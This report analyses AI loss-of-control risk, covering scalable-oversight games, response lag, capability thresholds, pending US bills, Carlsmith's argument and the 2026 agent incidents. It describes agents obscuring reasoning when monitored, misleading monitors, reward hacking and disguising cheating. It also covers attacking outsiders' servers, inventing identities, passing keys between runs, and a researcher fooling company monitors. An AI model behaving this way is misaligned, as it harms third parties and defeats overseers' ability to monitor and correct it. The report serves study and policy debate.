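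Models may also change their behaviour when they know they are being monitored. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, and Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning included a remark that evaluators were reading it. In earlier work, OpenAI warned that if agents learned to reshape or obscure their reasoning under observation, tests could make a system look safer than it is and monitoring would become less reliable. Agents can also mislead a monitor without trying to hide anything, as Mythos 5 did when its reasoning led a monitor to treat a real environment as simulated.

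### Can a weaker system oversee a stronger one?

If people can't follow everything a capable agent does, they may have to rely on AI overseers that are weaker than the agent but better understood. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well this works as the capability gap between overseer and agent grows.

The researchers treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. Each player had a rating like those in chess, where a 400-point lead gives odds of about ten to one. Greater general capability improves a model's play only within a certain range of capability. Below that range, the model plays too badly for small improvements to matter, and above it, there is nothing left to gain. The researchers fitted this pattern to language models playing four games: Mafia, a party game about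 finding secret traitors; Debate, in which a judge hears arguments for a right and a wrong answer; Backdoor Code, in which a reviewer looks for a flaw deliberately hidden in a program; and Wargames.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight when the overseen system is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success fell further as the gap grew. These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller steps make each check easier, but the whole process fails if any check fails. A simplified calculation with chess-style odds shows this trade-off. The head start in the table is an invented value for the advantage the overseer gets from having the easier job.

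| Overseer's head start | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |

Adding steps of oversight helps only if the overseer has a head start, because each step is another chance to fail. Even then, two steps work better than one, but four work worse than two. Designers of oversight should therefore look for arrangements that favour the overseer, such as those that make bad behaviour much harder to carry out than to detect.

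The four games are simple, the models are from 2025 or earlier, and real overseers can also restrict permissions or switch an agent off, so the figures do not estimate the chance of controlling a real system. AISI's later sandbox results, from a more realistic setting, point in the same direction, with newer agents getting past the monitor about three times as often as earlier ones. The monitor still caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes, which also suggests that the task matters.

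### Response lag

Safeguards fall behind when systems change faster than people can assess and respond to the changes. This response lag includes the time to notice a problem, understand it, choose a remedy and put it in place. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to learn that its own agents were responsible. AISI ended its runs within an hour of an alert, but its agents had already been acting against outsiders for three days.

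*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that developers quickly locked down their tests after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with capability. The lockdowns also took time. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it strengthened its security. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume at the start of October, about nine weeks after the incident.

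If task length doubles at a steady rate, we can calculate how much it grows during a delay:

growth = 2^(response lag ÷ doubling time)

| Response lag | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| One week (OpenAI identifying its agents) | 5% | 2% |
| Nine weeks (AISI's repairs) | About 50% | About 20% |
| Seven months (Anthropic discovering the January break-in by Opus 4.6) | 3.8 times | 1.8 times |

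Danger does not rise in proportion to task length, and some safeguards, such as disconnecting a computer, do not become less effective as models improve. The calculation matters most for safeguards that depend on what a model cannot do. A monitor that AISI's staff tested in July may have been adequate for July's models, but the test results are weaker evidence about how it would perform on a model released in October.

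### Can AI help control catch up?

The same AI skills that strain safeguards can also strengthen them. Hugging Face used AI to help detect its intruders, and Mozilla uses Mythos models to find weaknesses in Firefox. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, but five days after the release, SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers, with no sign of mass exploitation.

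Defenders have an advantage here because they can examine their own code before anyone attacks it, and a repaired flaw stays repaired. But a repair only protects the systems on which it has been installed. AI can shorten the time it takes to find a flaw much more easily than the time it takes a hospital or a small business to update its servers.

AI can also do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

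This is the best evidence that control could speed up along with capability. If the methods carry over to larger models, a company could work on many faults at once, and each new generation of models would be better at the research. The main limitation, stated in the title, is that the failures were well characterised. Somebody had already worked out what was wrong and how to measure it, which made the problem the kind of checkable task that AI does best. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved in ways nobody had thought to measure.

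AI is still poor at choosing which safety work is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. METR's test of evaluation design shows more progress. A year ago, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar". Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, though METR's staff would not have used any of its designs.

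### Tying safeguards to capability

Developers could keep the gap from widening by agreeing in advance that a model may not pass a certain level of capability until particular safeguards are ready. Several companies have such policies. The developer names a dangerous capability, decides how to test for it, and specifies the safeguards that must be working before anyone trains, uses or releases a model that has it. Capability and control don't need to be measured on a common scale, because each safeguard only has to be adequate for the capability it is paired with. The company also makes the difficult decision before it has a finished product and impatient customers.

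The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, because capability keeps growing while people build the safeguards. Suppose agents become too dangerous for some use at a time horizon of 100 hours, and the necessary safeguards take 7.2 months to build. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will quadruple in that time, so work has to start by the time the horizon reaches 25 hours. If the company tests its models only every 3.6 months, the horizon could double between tests, so the threshold should be 12.5 hours. The threshold would need to be even lower if the horizon grew faster or the safeguards took longer to build.

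Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will meet this threshold when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as they ever did before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had examined the same question from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

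Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. But a speed-up of 1.3 times would be well short of it and one of 3 times would be far beyond it, so the estimate does not settle the matter. Outsiders can't easily check it, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up progress would make the problem worse, but removing the evidence leaves the public dependent on Anthropic's judgement about when its own rule applies.

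### Do voluntary delays help?

At least one company has held back a model in response to safety tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

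The decision shows that a test result can stop a product's release. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem when a model fails a test, because a model that misbehaves even when it may suspect it is being tested is unlikely to be hiding better behaviour. But a company can still use a shelved model internally, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by November.

Anthropic has delayed training as well as releases. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

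The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is small partly because the delay affects one company's largest training run, while that company's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue. The effect would presumably be larger if every leading developer stopped for six weeks, but each has a commercial reason to wait for the others to stop first.

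Besides postponing dangerous capabilities, the delay could give Anthropic time to prepare for them. AISI needed about nine weeks to make its tests secure enough to resume, so six weeks of concentrated work could repair quite a lot. The delay would then be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as before. Its value depends on what Anthropic's staff do with the time, which outsiders can't yet see.

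Delays make customers wait longer for useful systems, may leave expensive computers doing less valuable work, and keep defenders from using better tools for finding flaws. A careful company that falls behind may also lose influence over how the technology develops, and a less careful one may take its place. This objection to delay is strongest when one company delays for a long time. It is much weaker for a delay of a few weeks, which is unlikely to change who leads the industry.

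### Could governments set the pace?

A law could bind every developer in a country at once, which would remove much of the disadvantage of going first. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

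| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

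Requiring approval before release would do little to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a regulator would have had no application to refuse. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of stopping it, if they could read the agents' reasoning and had the authority to stop a run.

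Liability, by contrast, does not require the government to know which safeguard is best, because a company that has to pay for the damage its agents do to outsiders has a reason to find out for itself. Liability helps less when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or when nobody can identify the agent's owner.

Limiting how fast capabilities grow would address response lag most directly, but it requires a measure of capability that regulators and developers both accept. METR's old set of tasks became unreliable within months as models outgrew it, and its estimates differ from the time horizons on companies' own work by a factor of more than 30. Limiting growth on one benchmark would also give developers a reason to improve models in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. Regulators could instead limit the computing used in training, which is easier to measure, but developers could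 still get more capability from the same amount of computing.

National laws also leave developers in other countries free to continue, and a slow or badly informed regulator could delay defensive tools along with dangerous ones. Response lag affects governments too. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the length of tasks that AI agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

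## How far does the evidence reach towards catastrophe?

People regained control in every known incident of summer 2026. Agents exceeded their limits many times and sometimes tried to hide it, but nobody has reported one that successfully resisted people determined to stop it. For an incident like these to become a permanent loss of control, agents would have to pursue harmful ends across many tasks, conceal this for a long time, secure resources that nobody could take away, and resist shutdown, and society would then have to fail to recover.

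Each of these steps needs its own evidence because, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, support for one step does not automatically support the whole chain. A system that can break through a security barrier may still be unable to avoid detection for long.

### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith carefully set out the case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and gave each a rough probability of coming true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had.

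| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
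| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He presented the numbers as subjective, and they are mainly useful for showing where a disagreement matters. Companies already sell agents that come close to his description, so a reader might now treat the first two steps as settled, which would raise the product to about 10 per cent. If the reader also gave the fifth step a 4 per cent chance instead of 40, the product would fall to about 1 per cent.

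The incidents of 2026 are mostly evidence for the third step, since people still wanted to use models that had attacked outsiders. They are weaker evidence for the fourth, because although the agents sought access nobody had given them, they did far less than a trillion dollars of damage. They provide little evidence about the fifth step, where Carlsmith's critics disagree with him most.

### What tests had shown by mid-2025

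Several of the abilities and tendencies in Carlsmith's argument can be tested separately. Uuk and colleagues took eight such properties from published accounts of how AI might escape control and examined 19 studies of them. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

Three researchers independently rated each assessment for three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A test of deception lacks it if the model is only repeating a familiar story. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result carries over to real use. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements.

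A study with any insufficient rating counted as speculative. Otherwise, a study with at least two reasonable ratings made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the result was evidence against it. The remaining studies made the property "weakly" plausible or implausible.

| Property | Assessments for and against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without supervision) | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
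| Autonomous replication (making and running copies of itself) | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 for | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
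| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome, so it doesn't show that loss of control is unlikely. The researchers also declined to combine the eight verdicts into one figure, because nobody knows how the properties would work together.

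The studies' weaknesses were often in the set-up. One study tested 16 major models in crises where they faced shutdown, but a model could preserve its goal only through a harmful act, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. In another, a model behaved differently when it thought nobody was monitoring it, but this difference was much smaller when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to its values. Uuk and colleagues also cite a comparison with ape language studies in the 1970s, when researchers were too quick to see human abilities in their animals.

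The scoring system also affects the verdicts. Several weak results count no more than one, so strategic deception, with four weakly plausible results, gets the same verdict as goal misgeneralisation, with one. Stricter scoring would make six of the eight properties speculative, while more generous scoring would make agency and strategic deception highly plausible. Only strategic deception stayed at least weakly plausible throughout.

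### What has changed since

The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and its conclusion about situational awareness is the most outdated. Among the 25 assessments, the only study to earn a top grade found that models failed tests of this property. By late 2026, Mythos 5.2 was considering that it might be in a test in nearly every run of one evaluation. But situational awareness also requires recognising when a situation is real, and a model that always suspected a test would be wrong whenever it did real work. Mythos 5 was badly wrong about the real people it attacked.

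The evidence for reward hacking is now much stronger. Uuk and colleagues could not tell whether models would hack rewards without artificial encouragement, but OpenAI has since found them doing so throughout its own training runs. Deception has also appeared outside the laboratory. In most of the earlier studies, researchers told or strongly nudged a model to deceive, but nobody told Mythos 5 to invent identities or the agents in the Hugging Face attack to disguise their cheating.

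There is less evidence of self-preservation. Some of the July agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. They might still have protected the group or its project, but no one had designed a test for that.

Real incidents have the external validity that the experiments lacked, but investigators have to reconstruct the agents' motives afterwards. They also can't rerun the event with one condition changed unless the developer lets them use the model.

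### Do harmful aims outlast the task?

A takeover would require an agent to have an aim that carries over from one task to the next. An agent that cheats on ten tasks may have no such aim, only a habit of cheating.

This behaviour is well documented. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) list further cases involving OpenAI's agents, including some that communicated through an old wiki and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Before any of this was public, METR had studied agents used inside four AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overreached on hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

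The July attack does not clearly change this. The agents were trying to get a good score, and most of what they stole was useful only for that. Agents that seek power for its own sake, or for some purpose beyond their task, are still conjectural.

But harmful activity can continue even if no single agent has a lasting aim. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents that took over an OpenAI research cluster in July had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were in a separate evaluation and found keys that the group behind that attack had left in a shared store. The keys still worked after most of that group was gone. If agents can pass a project on through notes and passwords, testers who look for persistent goals only inside a model may miss it.

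### How long could agents hide?

Some misbehaviour has gone unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in by Opus 4.6, but nobody was looking for it, so the delay is weak evidence about the model's ability to hide. The July agents tried to hide their actions from an automated scorer, not from people.

METR tested concealment more directly by giving the AI's role to a person. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors, because the monitors could read their reasoning.

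That conclusion depends on models having to write out long chains of reasoning. In the spring of 2026, METR judged that the most capable model at each company could not do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it out. Models can now solve much harder problems without written working than they could then. A plan to deceive a company for months would probably still need far more reasoning than a 40-minute maths problem, but the gap between what such a plan requires and what models can do without written working has narrowed.

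Nobody has shown that an agent can hide for months from people who are searching for it. We should be careful about drawing conclusions from this, since successful concealment would leave little evidence. However, the more an agent does, the more traces it leaves, and a hidden operation that did nothing would pose little threat.

### Could agents run an operation of their own?

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined what AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. The report gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, which make up much of the evidence in the review by Uuk and colleagues.

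METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. An agent could have a motive without seeking power, for example if more computing time would help it finish its task.

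Starting an operation is much easier than sustaining one. Agents can start with one gap that nobody is watching, but to continue they need running computers, working passwords and a way to restart after a failure, all while people are looking for the agents. METR found agents strong at engineering work that is easy to check but noticeably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills a lasting operation would need most.

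METR also warned that more robust operations would become substantially more plausible in the following months. The July attack began less than two months later. It was not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, although it did not know what they were doing. The agents' dependence on OpenAI became obvious on 12 July, when most of them stopped at once, apparently because something external ended their runs.

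We know less about what happened next. In an essay quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence does not rule out that agents ran a persistent operation inside OpenAI after 12 July, or even copied their own weights out of the company. He doubted that either had happened, "because we'd see the fires from space by now". This is not conclusive, because a small, quiet operation would not cause such visible damage. But it would still need computers, and OpenAI began searching for the agents on 19 July.

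### What if people tried to switch them off?

So far, almost all the evidence of resistance to shutdown comes from artificial tests, including the crisis scenarios described above. In one study, models tried to copy their own weights more often under conditions designed to provoke such attempts. The two studies of full replication in the review had conflicting results, and neither showed a model acquiring computers, avoiding detection and sustaining itself over time.

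A company can cut the power to its own computers, so to avoid being shut down, an agent would need to have already moved to other computers or made people unwilling to act. Sienicki and Sienicki list distributed systems, human dependence and late detection among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. Dependence is the most ordinary of these and requires no resistance from the agent. If a hospital relies on an AI system to schedule its operations and has dismissed the staff who used to do it, switching the system off would harm patients. The hospital's managers could still do so, but they might wait for proof that the system was dangerous.

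### Was July more than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Hugging Face attack might be the clearest warning shot we ever get. In an essay in her own name, quoted by Platformer, she wrote that it felt to her like more than half the distance to a complete takeover by AI.

Cotra was comparing the July events with the reward hacking known six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or opened answer files they were not supposed to see. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that outlasted many of them. Cotra argued that another jump that large in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She expected the leading agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

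The takeover would come later. The hidden agents would weaken the monitors and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would gradually gain control of how it developed AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems, which would give the agents a route to physical power.

"More than halfway" is a judgement of distance and doesn't give the probability of completing the remaining steps. If four steps remain and each has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing them all is about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. Someone who accepts everything Cotra says about July could hold either estimate.

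Cotra's claim also depends on whether the agents could have been more careful if they had wanted to. She thinks they easily could have, because they happened to be trying to fool a scorer rather than human investigators. METR found in May that agents were weak at stealth, which suggests that it might not have been so easy. Both could be right if agents have quickly become better at stealth, but the July agents left tens of thousands of messages in plain view, which is poor evidence that they could hide from people.

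Other specialists shared her alarm but did not adopt her estimate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most worried that AI systems might coordinate better and faster than humans. Ethan Perez, who leads alignment work at the company, said that no laboratory had a robust solution and that the right response was to act as if the attack had happened to Anthropic. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Perez included his own company in the criticism.

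Later models have complicated Cotra's forecast. She extrapolated trends in both what agents can do and what they tend to do, and Anthropic's newer models have gone out of bounds much less often in tests. If that improvement is real, one of the trends that worried her has reversed even as capability has kept rising. But the trend may have continued undetected if the models behave well only because they suspect they are being tested.

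### Does capability bring power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, well-known sceptics of AI takeover, dispute the inference that a highly capable system will also be a powerful one. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society through people and organisations that had to learn how to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. They define power as the ability to change the world, and argue that intelligence alone gives a system little of it.

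They also argue that institutions do not hand important decisions to untested systems. An AI system would first have to work reliably where mistakes matter less, and one that pursued its instructions without common sense would fail long before anyone trusted it with anything dangerous.

One reply is that agents can take access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's servers. Another reply is that a system may earn trust by performing well and then fail in a situation that earlier use did not cover, which is the danger in Anthropic's comparison with a mountain guide. Neither reply shows that agents could gain lasting power. The access at Hugging Face lasted about two days, until the company shut the agents out.

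Their position has developed since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly it has effects. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will sweep these obstacles aside and people who want to keep existing institutions unchanged.

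Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the need to establish safety. The researchers also ask whether drug testing could become faster, since a bottleneck can change.

They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on work that is easy to check and how well it does on open-ended work. When they had leading agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against any scenario in which agents rapidly improve themselves without human help. It is weaker evidence against Cotra's scenario, in which human researchers keep building better models and the hidden agents only have to influence them.

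Slow institutions do not offer much protection at the start of Cotra's scenario either. AI companies adopt their own systems faster than almost anyone else, so agents could gain influence inside them while hospitals and ministries were still writing procurement rules. Slow institutions would be more of an obstacle later, when agents tried to use their control of a company to gain control of anything else, though such institutions can also be slow to install safeguards.

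### What intelligence cannot do alone

A related objection is that an agent needs resources. It needs chips, electricity and people to maintain its data centre, and it needs machines or cooperative humans to affect the physical world. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat resources and coordination separately from intelligence. The July agents coordinated impressively by the standards of earlier AI, but they often overwrote one another's work, and they got all their computing power from the company they were evading.

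Agents could in principle buy or steal resources, or persuade people to provide them. Agents have stolen passwords and run programs on other people's servers, but when Mythos 5 pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code, the maintainer refused. No known agent has built up a supply of money and computers that would survive the loss of its developer.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more dismissive of the whole debate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, they trace the debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes discussion. That history may explain why some people find the idea of superintelligence attractive, but it isn't evidence for or against the idea. The worry is also older than they suggest, since Turing and Wiener had both raised it by 1960.

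Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, are at the other extreme. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that building them with anything like present methods should be expected to end in human extinction. They cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human examples and surpassed the best human players within days.

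Go is a poor guide to how quickly a system could take over the world. A program can easily play millions of games against itself under fixed rules. An agent cannot practise seizing power in this way, because the people and institutions it would have to overcome respond to what it does. Go is better evidence that human skill is not an upper limit. If a system surpassed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe would be weaker. Bensinger and colleagues make a claim about systems that do not yet exist, so the incidents of 2026 can neither confirm nor refute it.

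### Would society recover?

There is no direct evidence about the last step, because nothing AI agents have done has tested society's ability to recover. Hugging Face, for example, replaced its passwords and continued operating.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes, each of which needs a different argument. Human extinction is the hardest to establish. People live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors who could adapt. Someone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Irreversible collapse is easier to establish because some people could remain alive, but someone predicting it must still explain why the survivors could never rebuild a viable civilisation.

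People could be permanently disempowered without a disaster, by handing over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better or because competitors have already done so. Each transfer might be sensible and even popular. The loss would become permanent only when people no longer had a realistic way to take the decisions back. They could still take them back if they kept the legal right to overrule the systems, the skills to replace them and institutions able to change the arrangement.

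The research described here covers this gradual route least. Uuk and colleagues deliberately left it out. METR studied agents that might act without permission, whereas in gradual disempowerment people give permission at every stage. The relevant evidence would come from studying organisations, for example to find out whether a bank that has automated its lending could still do the work without AI.

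Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, the ability of society to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Unlike alignment and monitoring, it can help even when nobody foresaw the failure. Working backups help a hospital whether a rogue agent, a criminal or a flood caused the failure. But resilience helps little against a permanent loss of human control, because the people who would organise the recovery are no longer in charge.

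### What do experts disagree about?

Part of the disagreement among experts is about how fast AI will advance. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Somebody who expects a plateau can reasonably treat the incidents of 2026 as a security problem that companies will learn to manage, while somebody who expects acceleration will worry that companies won't have time to learn.

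The safety report's own contributors disagree on this question. Kapoor and Bommasani were among its writers, and Narayanan was a senior adviser alongside Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton has said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50 per cent. Such different figures from one expert are a reason not to read much into the exact numbers.

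In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, were worried enough to call on the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. Platformer reports that investors dismissed talk of a slowdown as the leading companies' attempt to shape regulation in their favour. The companies do have an interest in favourable regulation, but a slowdown would also cost them sales.

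Experts also disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". For most technologies, governments can wait for accidents and learn from them. The changes made after July suggest that this also works for the early steps towards a loss of control, but conclusive evidence of the last step would arrive too late to use.
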